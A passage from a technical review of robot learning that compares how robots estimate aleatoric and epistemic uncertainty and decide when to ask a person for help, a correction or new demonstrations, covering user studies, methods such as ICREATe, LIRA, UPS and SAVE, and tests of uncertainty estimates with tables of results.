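The researchers then tested the policy with 20 people, who supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking labels on photographs. Each person completed three 10-minute sessions in random order. In one session the robot never called, and in another it followed a fixed rule, calling when it had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had found no new ground for 10 seconds.

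| Average per session | No calls | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Calls | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Calls followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time to recover after a call | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Reported workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored more ground with fewer interruptions. The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant, and people did not trust the robot more or find individual calls more useful.

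Progress after a call does not prove that the call helped, because the robot might have freed itself. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation, once with help and once without. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help, which is direct evidence of the difference that matters in the cost rule. However, the policy learned from progress after help without subtracting what the robot would have achieved alone, so some recoveries that the robot would have made anyway may have counted as benefits of help.

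A much simpler rule calls the operator whenever the robot is predicted to make little progress alone and enough progress with help. In simulation, with operators modelled on experts, the robot explored 199 m² under the fixed rule, 219 m² under this simpler rule and 232 m² under the learned policy. Most of the learned policy's gain over the fixed rule therefore came from the two predictions. The outdoor study did not include the simpler rule, so it is unclear whether people would notice the remaining gain.

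### Interruptions and late handovers

Fewer calls can help even if each one takes longer. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots on the ring task and play a memory card game whenever no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, people received 7.9 calls on average and found 33 pairs of cards, while the robots completed 9.2 tasks. With SafeDAgger, people received 22.1 calls and found 17.7 pairs, while the robots completed 3.0 tasks. In another session, without the game, the researchers told people to watch all three robots constantly and decide for themselves when to step in, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks.

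Requests for help also become a greater burden as one person supervises more robots. Ten robots that each need 2 minutes of help every 20 minutes would take up all of that person's time, and whenever two called at once, one would have to wait. False alarms make these waits longer and may lead people to ignore the robots. An uncertainty threshold for asking that suits one robot with its own operator can therefore be far too low for a fleet.

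H, the probability of failure with help, rises if the situation gets worse while the robot waits. If the person takes over so late that half of the attempts fail even with help, the example threshold rises from 15% to 60%. The robot should often ask before then, when help is more likely to work.

Most of the experiments leave this delay out. Chernova and Veloso paused their simulator during each request, Zhang and Cho's expert took over instantly, and Jiang and colleagues' simulated operators always responded at once. Zhang and Cho also trained one version of their safety network to predict deviations a second in advance, and it performed similarly. But a car at 50 mph covers 22 m in a second, and a driver who needs three seconds to look up and take the wheel would travel 67 m in that time.

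Reported detection times can also be misleading. FIPER's average alarm came 30% of the way through the maximum run length with its best-scoring threshold and 47% with the conservative one. If the maximum is one minute, the difference is about 10 seconds. Neither figure measures the time left before the failure, which determines whether a person could have prevented it.

A robot that calls for help therefore needs something safe to do until help arrives. Chernova and Veloso's robot takes no action while it waits but keeps checking its surroundings, and it carries on by itself if the situation becomes clear again. This works when standing still is safe, but a car on a motorway cannot safely stop in its lane, and an arm holding a full pan must stay stiff enough to support it.

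## Choosing between a question, a correction and new demonstrations

A robot that calls a person also has to decide what to ask for. A person can answer a question in seconds but may need minutes to record a demonstration, and neither helps if it addresses the wrong problem.

| What makes the robot unsure | Useful request |
|---|---|
| People carry the bowl along slightly different paths, all of them safe | None |
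| There are two bowls on the table, and the user could mean either | A question: "which bowl?" |
| The robot can do most of the task but catches the bowl on the door frame | A correction at the door |
| Nobody has shown the robot how to open this kind of microwave | New demonstrations |

Knowing whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic narrows the choice of request but does not settle it. The varied paths and the two bowls both create aleatoric uncertainty, but the robot needs to ask only about the bowls. Uncertainty is epistemic at both the door frame and the unfamiliar microwave. A short correction may be enough at the door frame, while the microwave requires whole demonstrations.

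### Separate estimates during teaching

In *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback*, Celemin and Kober (2023) estimate both kinds of uncertainty while a person teaches the robot. Their method, ICREATe, works with policies that pick each action from a fixed list, such as left, right or straight ahead.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they build an ensemble into a single network. After one shared layer, the network splits into several heads of different depths and widths, and each head predicts the probability of each action. As in other ensembles, the heads start from different random weights and train on different random batches. The variance of their predictions is the estimate.

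To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, another head predicts how likely the policy is to contradict the teacher. The program checks the policy's choices against the stored feedback and counts a choice as a mistake if it differs from an action the teacher demonstrated or rewarded, or repeats one the teacher punished. A large enough network can learn any consistent set of feedback, so mistakes that persist after training suggest that the feedback is inconsistent.

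Suppose the teacher has given ten answers in the same situation, six for left and four for right. The policy chooses left, which contradicts four of the ten answers, so the predicted chance of a mistake is about 40%. The ensemble's heads have all learned from these answers and roughly agree on a 60:40 split, so the epistemic estimate is low. Early in training, the two estimates are harder to tell apart because the policy also makes mistakes on consistent answers it hasn't learned yet. Celemin and Kober welcome this side effect because the robot then asks about situations that need more practice.

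In ICREATe, the robot alerts the teacher when its estimate of either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty exceeds the threshold for that kind. In the user study, the alert was the same smiley beside the screen for both kinds. The two estimates therefore determine when the robot asks for help, but the teacher decides what help to give.

The teacher can take over and demonstrate the right action, or can reward or punish the action the robot has just taken. The training target is one for a demonstrated or rewarded action and zero for all others. If the teacher punishes an action, the target is zero for that action and one for all others, which makes the punished action less likely and the others slightly more likely.

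The teacher can also stay silent. Once the alert has lasted about 1.3 seconds, the program treats further silence as approval and stores the robot's own actions as rewarded. According to an earlier model of response times, 95% of people would have reacted by then. A teacher who is busy or unsure can switch off this automatic approval, but if a distracted teacher forgets, the robot will learn to repeat its own mistakes.

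### Teachers who make mistakes

Many interactive learning methods assume that the teacher is always right. Celemin and Kober tested their method with a simulated teacher that gave wrong feedback in 40% of its interventions. The tasks were CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and the Atari games Skiing, Pong and Enduro.

The table compares methods that learned only from corrections. The baseline is HG-DAgger, in which the teacher decides when to step in. Here, the teacher also receives alerts about epistemic uncertainty. Higher scores are better, including in Skiing, where scores are negative.

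| Method | CartPole | Skiing | Pong | Enduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger with epistemic alerts | 107.6 | −9,540 | 4.8 | 79.3 |
| ICREATe without approval by silence | 129.3 | −8,609 | 12.5 | 84.9 |
| Full ICREATe | 188.7 | −6,623 | 16.4 | 99.5 |

Adding alerts for aleatoric uncertainty improved every score, but counting silence as approval raised scores by more on every task except Pong. The published results give one score per setting with no spread across runs, so small differences, such as 79.3 versus 84.9 on Enduro, may be due to chance.

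Corrections also taught the robot more than evaluations (rewards and punishments). When evaluations made up half the feedback, full ICREATe's score fell from 16.4 to 4.9 on Pong and from 99.5 to 57.7 on Enduro. If a robot has nine possible actions, a correction identifies the right one, while a punishment rules out only one. Evaluations are still useful when a teacher can recognise a bad move but does not know a better one.

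In CartPole, the aleatoric estimate rose as conflicting answers accumulated, then fell as the robot asked about them. The estimate can fall far only if people answer more reliably when the robot asks, because by definition more data alone should not reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, one right and one wrong answer put the chance of a mistake at 50%. If the next nine answers are all right, it falls to 1 in 11, or 9%, but if the teacher is still wrong 40% of the time, it settles near 40%. In the experiment, the estimate fell further when the simulated teacher made no mistakes in response to aleatoric alerts.

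Repeated answers can help even if the teacher never improves, because the policy follows the majority. If there are two possible actions and each independent answer is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time after three answers and 85% after 25. The policy can be right even though its aleatoric estimate stays high.

Fourteen people without a technical background in robotics or machine learning also trained the Skiing policy. They used each of five versions for ten minutes, in random order, and could give both corrections and evaluations.

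| Alerts | Final score | Instances of feedback | Mental demand (0 to 100) | Satisfaction (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −15,387 | 14,473 | 68.2 | 0.43 |
| Epistemic | −10,872 | 13,196 | 58.9 | 0.66 |
| Aleatoric | −8,554 | 12,049 | 44.6 | 1.05 |
| Both | −7,752 | 10,432 | 42.5 | 0.77 |
| Both, with silence as approval | −7,034 | 9,240 | 41.4 | 0.89 |

People trained a better policy with less feedback and less mental effort when they received both kinds of alert. They were most satisfied with aleatoric alerts alone and found the combination slightly more irritating. The study is small, but its results are consistent with the simulations.

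Celemin and Kober also used ICREATe on a real KUKA arm. An expert with a gamepad taught it to push a box into place, intercept a moving object and stop a ball swinging from a rope, first along a line and then in circles. The interception task took about 20 minutes to learn. The method worked on the physical robot, but Celemin and Kober did not compare it with another method in these trials.

ICREATe's aleatoric estimate cannot distinguish a teacher's mistakes from a harmless choice. Like Chernova and Veloso's robot, a robot using ICREATe keeps asking for help when there are two safe routes around a box, because either route contradicts about half of the teacher's answers. The requests may stop if the teacher starts consistently picking one side, but the teacher will have spent time on a choice that did not matter.

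### Editing conflicting demonstrations

A program can also remove such a conflict without asking anyone. *Imitation Learning with Inconsistent Demonstrations through Uncertainty-based Data Manipulation* (Valletta, Pérez-Dattari and Kober, 2021) uses aleatoric uncertainty to find demonstrations that conflict because several actions are equally good. For instance, people may pass an obstacle on different sides, or a robot's joints may reach the same hand position in several ways. The paper's algorithm changes the dataset so that a neural network can fit it. On real robots, policies trained on the altered data consistently achieved their goals.

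The earlier box example shows why this can work. If an engineer deletes every demonstration that passes on the right, the variance drops from 0.0104 to 0.0004 square metres, and the mean path passes safely to the left of the box instead of running into it.

Valletta and colleagues select among existing demonstrations to remove spread that more demonstrations from the same people would have reproduced. They call the uncertainty this lowers "otherwise irreducible". Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given way of producing the dataset, including the choice of which demonstrations to keep.

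If an editor deletes every demonstration of the right-hand route, the robot has no alternative when something blocks the left. Editing is also dangerous if the demonstrators chose their route for a reason that the robot cannot observe. Suppose they always passed on the open side, but the policy has no camera. If the editor deletes the demonstrations of one side to make the data consistent, the robot will confidently take the other side even when it is blocked. A high aleatoric estimate shows that the demonstrations differ, but a person may need to say whether the difference matters.

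### Asking which object a motion refers to

Demonstrations can be ambiguous even when they agree. Suppose a person shows a robot how to grasp a cup that stands on a coaster. If the cup and the coaster are later separated, the robot does not know which of the two it should go to. Franzese, Celemin and Kober address this problem in *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection* with a method called LIRA. A reference frame is a coordinate system attached to an object, so the robot has to work out which object's frame determines its goal.

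LIRA handles each segment of the movement in turn:

1. For every object, it computes where the goal would be if the movement referred to that object.
2. If there are several demonstrations, it favours the objects relative to which the goal varied least.
3. It applies simple rules of thumb. For example, if an object moves along with the closed gripper, the robot was probably reaching for that object just before.
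4. It groups objects whose goals coincide in the current scene. If more than one group remains, the robot moves towards the goal of the largest group and asks for feedback.

The grouping prevents unnecessary questions. While the cup is on the coaster, both interpretations lead to the same place, so the robot does not need to know which is correct. After a person confirms a group, LIRA keeps all the objects in it as candidates and may have to ask again if those objects later move apart.

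People can answer by labeling the goal as right or wrong, pushing the arm in the right direction, or moving the hand close to the correct goal. Moving the hand to the goal takes more physical effort than labeling but gives more information. With five possible goals, it identifies the correct one in a single attempt, while right-or-wrong answers may require four.

This uncertainty is epistemic, because a demonstration with the cup and coaster apart would resolve it. A thousand more demonstrations with the cup on the coaster would not, because, as with Young's wine glasses, only data from a different situation helps. Questions can help with epistemic uncertainty as well as aleatoric uncertainty. Here, a simple answer can replace the missing demonstration because the robot has already narrowed the possibilities to a few candidates.

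Twelve engineering students tested LIRA by teaching a robot arm to stack six numbered boxes in three pairs. In the comparison system, the robot chose at random between equally plausible objects, and the student gave a full new demonstration whenever it chose wrongly. This took four demonstrations in total, and each new one took about two minutes. With LIRA, the students gave one full demonstration and then pushed the arm when necessary, with about one second of physical contact per correction. LIRA cut the teaching time by at least half, and the robot never stacked the boxes wrongly. The students also reported a lower workload with LIRA on all six questions.

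The comparison shows that asking is better than guessing, but a teacher who knew which objects to separate might have needed fewer than four demonstrations. The students had never guided a robot by hand, and Franzese and colleagues argue that such users can't be expected to know which demonstrations a robot needs.

LIRA can choose only among interpretations on its list. If a person puts a cup halfway between a spoon and a box of cereal, neither object alone determines the goal. Franzese and colleagues therefore also let goals depend on pairs of objects, but six objects form 15 pairs, so the robot may need to ask more questions. Like ICREATe, LIRA can treat silence as approval. If a user looks away while the robot waits at the wrong goal, LIRA may delete the correct interpretation from its list.

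### Act, ask or request a correction

LIRA assumes that the robot can carry out the movement once it knows the goal. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, combine uncertainty about what the user wants with uncertainty about whether the robot can do it. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), decides before each phase of a task, such as grasping or placing:

1. The policy generates ten possible action sequences.
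2. A world model, which is a network that predicts future camera images from the current image and the robot's actions, predicts the outcome of each sequence. The policy plans only a short stretch at a time, so the two networks take turns until they reach the end of the phase.
3. A vision-language model, which can process images and text, describes each outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot puts the cup in the left bin". The program merges descriptions that mean the same thing.
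4. A vision-language model estimates how likely each description is to match the user's instruction. The options also include "none of the above".
5. The program keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off. It sets this cut-off by conformal prediction, as KnowNo does.

If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user, adds the answer to the instruction and chooses again. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movement by remote control. These corrections train a small extra network that adjusts the original policy's actions.

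The program usually removes harmless variation when it merges the descriptions. If all ten sequences put the cup in the left bin along different paths, they become a single option and don't trigger a request to a person. A score based on the spread of the sampled actions might have triggered one.

Vision-language models tend to be overconfident when an instruction is vague. Suppose a user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten sequences use the right-hand hole. If the program asks directly which option fits, the model is likely to pick the right-hand hole. UPS instead has the model list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and then judge the options separately for each one:

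P(option) = ∑ P(option given meaning) × P(meaning)

No sequence uses the left-hand hole, so if left and right are equally likely, the right-hand hole gets 50% and "none of the above" gets the other 50%. Both options remain, so the robot asks which hole the user wants. If the user says "left", only "none of the above" remains, and the robot requests a correction. The question comes first because whether the robot lacks a skill depends on what the user wants.

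UPS also calibrates its cut-off differently from KnowNo. KnowNo is designed to keep at least one acceptable option, while UPS is designed to keep all of them so that the user can see the full choice. Two acceptable options cannot both have a probability above 50%, so keeping both requires a lower cut-off. Yuan and colleagues used 80 instructions for calibration, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. The scores they report imply a cut-off between about 30% and 50%. Their rule does not cover the case where no option passes the cut-off. With a cut-off of 30%, for example, four options at 25% each would leave the robot with no option and no instruction to ask for help.

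### Success rates and human effort

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS with a real arm that put a cup into one of two bins and a block into one of two holes. In simulation, an arm placed a square nut on a peg with the nut's handle facing left or right. The table shows success rates for the cup and nut tasks, each based on 20 trials. The two DAgger methods also trained a correcting network, using the same number of corrected runs as UPS.

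| Method | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous instruction | Nut, clear instruction | Nut, ambiguous instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 35% | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| Selection without calibration | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0% |
| UPS with questions | 85% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| UPS with questions and learned corrections | 90% | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| HG-DAgger | 50% | 55% | 60% | 45% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 40% | 50% | 45% | 30% |

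Most of the improvement on clear instructions came from choosing among sampled actions, while questions helped mainly when instructions were ambiguous. Learning from corrections then added 5 to 15 percentage points, but 5 points is only one more success in 20 trials. The comparison with the DAgger methods does not isolate the quality of the corrections UPS requests, because UPS can also ask questions and choose among actions during testing.

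Human effort is the average share of time steps in which a person had to help:

| Method | Cup | Block | Nut (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | 6% | 5% | 5.8% |
| HG-DAgger | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 16% | 26% | 27% |

In these figures, each question counts as one time step. If a robot takes ten steps per second, that is a tenth of a second, far less than anyone needs to read and answer a question. With a more realistic time for each question, UPS's one-point advantage over HG-DAgger on the block task could disappear. But HG-DAgger needs someone to watch the robot constantly, which the figures also leave out. The large gap between UPS and EnsembleDAgger is more convincing, since EnsembleDAgger often requested help when its models' predictions differed on details of a movement that did not affect the outcome.

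### How far the three responses match the two kinds

The choice between asking a question and requesting a correction partly matches the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When an instruction fits two bins equally well, the uncertainty is aleatoric given the image and the instruction, and the answer to a question adds the missing input. The uncertainty is epistemic if the policy has never learned to put a block in a certain hole, and corrections can teach it that skill.

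This match does not always hold. Several options may also remain because the vision-language model cannot interpret a word in the instruction, which is epistemic uncertainty in that model. A question is still the right response, since the user can rephrase. "None of the above" may be the only option left because something blocks the hole, and more training would not help then.

"None of the above" can also result from unlucky sampling. If the policy generates a suitable action 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of ten samples will be suitable. Drawing more samples would then take less effort than calling a person.

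Uncertainty can still be high when only one action remains. Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model predicts outcomes correctly and that the descriptions are accurate and complete. If the world model wrongly predicts that a cup will land upright, the robot may act without asking, because the probabilities describe only the choice between the predicted outcomes. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding the world model's uncertainty in future work, and attribute UPS's lower success on the block and nut tasks partly to the difficulty of predicting precise contact.

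### Choosing which demonstrations to request

Corrections suit a robot that is already at work. If engineers can prepare the robot beforehand, they can instead collect the demonstrations that would be most useful. SAVE, which Römer and colleagues built on velocity-field disagreement (VFD), directs collection to tasks with high epistemic uncertainty.

SAVE starts with an ensemble of two fine-tuned copies of a pretrained policy. Engineers also provide a set of possible starting scenes for each task. In every round, the program does the following:

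1. It computes VFD for each starting scene, without moving the robot.
2. It averages the scores within each task to get the task's uncertainty U.
3. It draws a task at random, with a probability proportional to U^τ.
4. Within that task, it selects the scene with the highest VFD and requests a demonstration from there.
5. It repeats the draw until it has a full batch of demonstrations, then fine-tunes both copies on a mixture of old and new data so that they do not forget earlier skills.

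The number τ controls how strongly SAVE favours uncertain tasks. The table shows the probabilities for three tasks with uncertainties of 1, 2 and 4.

| τ | Task with U = 1 | Task with U = 2 | Task with U = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 15% | 83% |

The random draw matters because scores become outdated within a batch. The first new demonstration of a task may remove much of its uncertainty, but the program recomputes VFD only after the next round of training. If it always chose the task with the highest score, it could use the whole batch on a task that needed only one demonstration. Averaging over scenes also prevents a few odd scenes from dominating the choice.

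Römer and colleagues compared SAVE in simulation with several other ways of choosing demonstrations. The table gives average success over the last three rounds. Push-T is the block-pushing task, and the other rows are for policies trained on LIBERO-Long's household tasks.

| Task or policy | Random choice | Best alternative | SAVE with VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 46.3% | 54.3% | 59.3% |
| SmolVLA | 52.6% | 61.0% | 66.1% |
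| X-VLA | 45.1% | 51.0% | 52.9% |
| FastWAM | 64.8% | 71.6% | 74.8% |

With SmolVLA, SAVE needed about half as many demonstrations as random choice to reach the same success rate. Success rose by 11.1 percentage points when tasks were chosen by uncertainty instead of uniformly, and by another 3.4 when scenes within each task were also chosen by uncertainty. The best alternative for SmolVLA and Push-T was SAVE's selection rule with the Gaussian score in place of VFD, so part of the gain comes from the rule and part from VFD's better estimate. On Push-T, where the researchers could do ten training runs, SAVE with VFD beat that alternative in nine of them.

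The real-robot experiment used the same three bowl and Lego tasks as the failure-detection tests. After 15 rounds of ten demonstrations each, SAVE reached an average success rate of 47%. The paper's summary says that SAVE improved final success from 39% to 47%. Römer and colleagues report that SAVE finished 8 to 25 percentage points above the other methods and that random choice came second. The 39% is therefore the success rate of random choice after the same 150 demonstrations, not the robot's starting level.

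"Success" here includes partial credit for each completed phase, so a robot that lifts the bowl but fails to place it still scores above zero. The advantage is also uncertain because each evaluation used only 30 attempts. Even if three training runs brought the total to 90 per method, the standard error of the difference could be about 7 points, almost as large as the difference itself. The result is consistent with the simulations but is weak evidence on its own. On the real robot, choosing scenes for visual variety and using SAVE with the Gaussian score both did worse than random choice, although both had matched or beaten it in most simulations.

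SAVE selects only from the tasks and scenes that engineers provide. If none of them includes a wine glass, it cannot show that the robot needs a demonstration with one. Because it scores only the opening image, it can also miss difficult contact later in a task. It does not estimate how much a demonstration of one task would help with another. If a demonstration of opening one drawer would also teach the robot to open three others, it may be worth more than a demonstration of an isolated task with higher uncertainty.

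## Tests of whether the estimates identify missing knowledge

SAVE requests demonstrations where an epistemic score is high, which makes sense only if a high score means that relevant demonstrations are missing. A fair test has to rule out the possibility that the score predicts failure because it rises on every difficult task, including tasks that more demonstrations would not make easier.

### Changing one kind at a time

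A fair test needs data in which aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty vary independently. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) propose changing one while holding the other fixed.

| What the tester changes | Aleatoric estimate should | Epistemic estimate should |
|---|---|---|
| More data with the same spread | Stay the same | Fall |
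| More spread with the same amount of data | Rise | Stay nearly the same |

Total uncertainty falls when testers add data and rises when they add spread. If they check only whether the epistemic estimate responds to data and the aleatoric estimate responds to spread, total uncertainty passes both checks. De Jong and colleagues call this the total uncertainty trap. To avoid it, testers also need to check that each estimate stays the same when only the other kind of uncertainty changes.

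The table says "nearly" because noisy demonstrations are less informative, so a small rise in the epistemic estimate can be correct.

### Why rejecting uncertain cases is a poor test

The test also needs an outcome measure that doesn't reward detecting difficulty alone. In one common test, a model refuses its most uncertain cases and researchers measure its errors on the rest. Suppose half of a robot's jobs involve ripe figs, which burst 30% of the time no matter who handles them. The other half involve an unfamiliar microwave, where the robot fails 20% of the time and the best possible policy would fail 2%.

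| Jobs the robot refuses | Failures on the rest | Avoidable failures on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Figs | 20% | 18% |
| Microwave | 30% | 0% |

A good epistemic score would flag the microwave, where the robot lacks knowledge. But that score would do worse on the rejection test than one that flags the figs, because refusing the figs leaves fewer failures than refusing the microwave would.

The last column measures regret, the amount by which a model's expected error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) shows that, to find inputs for which it has too little data, a model should refuse according to its expected regret. In the paper's example, a model learns a straight line from ten points, most of them near x = 0. A model that refuses whenever its total uncertainty exceeds 2 will never answer at x = 0, even after a million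 examples, because the noise variance there is 2.66. One that refuses when its expected regret exceeds 1 will answer there, because ten examples reduce the regret to about 0.3.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove a more general result. Whatever limits an engineer sets on error and regret, the best score for deciding what to refuse has the form

(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic

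with λ between ½ and 1. The ordinary rejection test corresponds to λ = ½, which ranks cases by total uncertainty. Only at λ = 1 is the epistemic part alone the best score.

Measuring regret requires knowing the best possible prediction. Paplhám and colleagues approximated it with the share of people who chose each label, using images that many people had labelled. They compared fourteen methods, and some ranked near the top on one test and near the bottom on another.

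Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not a substitute for measuring regret. The ideal detector compares how common an input is in the unfamiliar set and in the training set, without considering the model's errors. Flagging a harmless change in the background would therefore count as a correct detection.

### Evidence from image classification

Much of the early evidence on separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty comes from image classifiers and small artificial problems. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) trained networks on a noisy curve for inputs from 0 to 10 and tested them from 10 to 15. The standard deviation of the true noise kept growing, to about 50% higher at 15 than at 10. An ensemble of five networks predicted constant noise beyond 10, so its aleatoric estimate was wrong where it had no training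 data.

They judged ensembles the best overall at separating the two kinds of uncertainty, although another method did very well on the curve with one training setting. This ranking is based on plots of the curve and five ambiguous photographs of faces, so it is suggestive at best.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran a much larger comparison on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For the twelve methods that allow an entropy split, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. *Position* notes that, as a result, aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as epistemic ones. Epistemic estimates likewise predicted disagreement between human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones.

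Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so models know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part at 0.45 or less and concluded that the splitting formulas had failed. They found a more promising pair of scores in an ordinary network's confidence and a separate measure of how far an image's features lie from the training data, which had a correlation of only 0.15. However, they had tuned the distance measure on the same kinds of image corruption they used to test it, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption became stronger.

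High correlations also occur outside image classification. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates reached 0.91 for one model. The correlation fell when the researchers removed the cases with the highest total uncertainty, which they took as a sign that the models had learned to tell the two kinds apart. This is weak evidence, because removing cases where the sum of two quantities is high tends to lower their correlation anyway.

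Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be highly correlated even when both are correct. If transparent cups are both hard to see and rare in a robot's demonstrations, correct estimates of both kinds will be high for them. De Jong and colleagues and Paplhám and colleagues object to judging a method by the correlation alone for this reason.

De Jong and colleagues instead trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data, then shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. The results were mixed for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its epistemic estimate fell as data increased and had almost no correlation (0.015) with the errors caused by label noise. But its aleatoric estimate, which should not depend on the amount of data, had an absolute correlation of 0.95 with the errors caused by changing that amount.

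The result was much worse when the researchers fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on a smaller image collection. The copies' epistemic estimates were very low overall, and their correlation with noise-related errors was above 0.9, compared with 0.31 for networks trained from scratch on the same collection. These tests compare averages over whole datasets, so they do not show whether the estimates are right for individual images.

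### Tests with a known answer

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) created data for which the true uncertainty can be computed. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the outputs from random functions with known noise. They could then calculate how much the functions that fitted the training data differed at any input.

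In a test of 17 methods across 312 tasks, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The correlation between the true aleatoric and epistemic values was 0.42. For an ordinary ensemble of networks, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.36, so they were no more correlated than the true values. Some other methods mixed the two kinds of uncertainty, and for one of them the correlation was 1.00.

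These figures measure epistemic uncertainty as the spread of functions that fit the data. Wizgall and colleagues prefer a broader definition that also includes the model's systematic error, the bias described in the first section. Every method's estimates matched this broader quantity less well, and under this definition most methods' aleatoric and epistemic estimates were more entangled than the true values.

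They also used wine data to check whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good substitute for such a test. Models trained on white wines had to use their epistemic scores to recognise red wines. With all wines included, the methods ranked much as they had in the main tests. When the researchers compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, ensembles came first, and the two methods that had done best in the main tests were close to guessing. The detection test therefore favoured different methods depending on how the unfamiliar wines differed from the familiar ones.

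### What carries over to robots

The designs of these tests apply to robots more readily than their numerical results do. A classifier chooses one label, while a robot policy generates a long sequence of actions and may have several good options. The same policy can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from the same starting scene. VFD compares velocity fields instead of label probabilities, so the correlations on ImageNet do not indicate how well it separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

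The result for fine-tuned copies is the most worrying, because Römer and colleagues also build their VLA ensembles from fine-tuned copies. Their correlation test varied the number of demonstrations the policies were trained on, but not how much the demonstrators disagreed, so it is unclear whether VFD would stay low for a large policy trained on many varied demonstrations.

Methods that measure distances between a network's features can be misled by feature collapse, in which the network maps very different inputs onto nearly the same features, so that an unfamiliar input looks familiar. Wizgall and colleagues also found that limiting how strongly each layer can stretch its inputs made the features preserve distances better. For four methods that read one network's features, this raised the correlation between their estimates and the true epistemic uncertainty, in the broader sense, by 0.10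 to 0.11. It did not help ensembles.

### A Gaussian process on a policy's features

In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (October 2026) apply a Gaussian process to the features of a single trained VLA model. Their method, the kernel-variance head, works as follows:

1. Run the policy on observations from its training demonstrations and store its internal features for each. Such a list of features is called an embedding.
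2. Rescale the embeddings so that groups of strongly correlated features do not dominate the distances between them.
3. Run the policy on a new observation and compute the variance of a Gaussian process at its embedding.

The variance follows the earlier formula for Gaussian processes, with a prior variance of 1. It is therefore close to 1 far from all the demonstrations and close to 0 at any of them. It does not depend on the demonstrated actions, so two good routes around a box do not by themselves raise it, whereas in a KMP they do. The head leaves the policy unchanged and needs no separate training.

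Keller and colleagues tested two versions on SmolVLA. One, the context head, reads features that combine the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state. The other, the action head, reads features from the part of the network that generates actions, near the end of the process that turns noise into an action. Neither version protects against feature collapse, because that would have required retraining the policy.

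### Task success and referral

In their main experiment, Keller and colleagues repeated the set-up of Römer and colleagues on LIBERO-Long, the ten simulated household tasks. The policy began with 1,437 demonstrations covering three of the ten tasks and 30 others. They evaluated every score before adding more demonstrations and again after ten rounds of adding them at random, and averaged the results over three training runs.

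They also tested referral, in which the robot hands its most uncertain starting scenes to a stronger policy that has seen demonstrations of all ten tasks. The stronger policy succeeded in about 80% of attempts, compared with 24% for the robot's own policy at first and about 50% after ten rounds. Each handover counts only for how much it raises the success rate, so an uncertainty score gains nothing on average by picking scenes where chance affects both policies equally. The referral test therefore comes closer than the rejection test to measuring regret.

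The referral score is 0 for handing over scenes at random and 1 for choosing them perfectly with hindsight. It covers every share of scenes the robot could hand over. The correlation is again the negative of Spearman's rank correlation with task success.

| Score | Policies to train | Correlation with task success | Referral across all scenes | Referral within tasks, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
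| Context head | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Action head | 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| VFD | 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Gaussian fit to the ensemble's actions | 2 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Entropy of one policy's samples | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | – | 0.82 | 0.52 | – |

Without a second policy, the kernel-variance heads did about as well as VFD. The correlations for the context head and VFD differed by 0.02, which is well within the margin of error. The experiment also supports the earlier results, because the seven scores that Römer and colleagues had compared came out in the same order.

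Referral became harder as the robot learned. Before the new demonstrations, all four methods (the two heads, VFD and the Gaussian fit) scored between 0.63 and 0.65 across all scenes. After ten rounds, the two heads scored just under 0.4, VFD 0.31 and the Gaussian fit 0.20.

### Counting demonstrations

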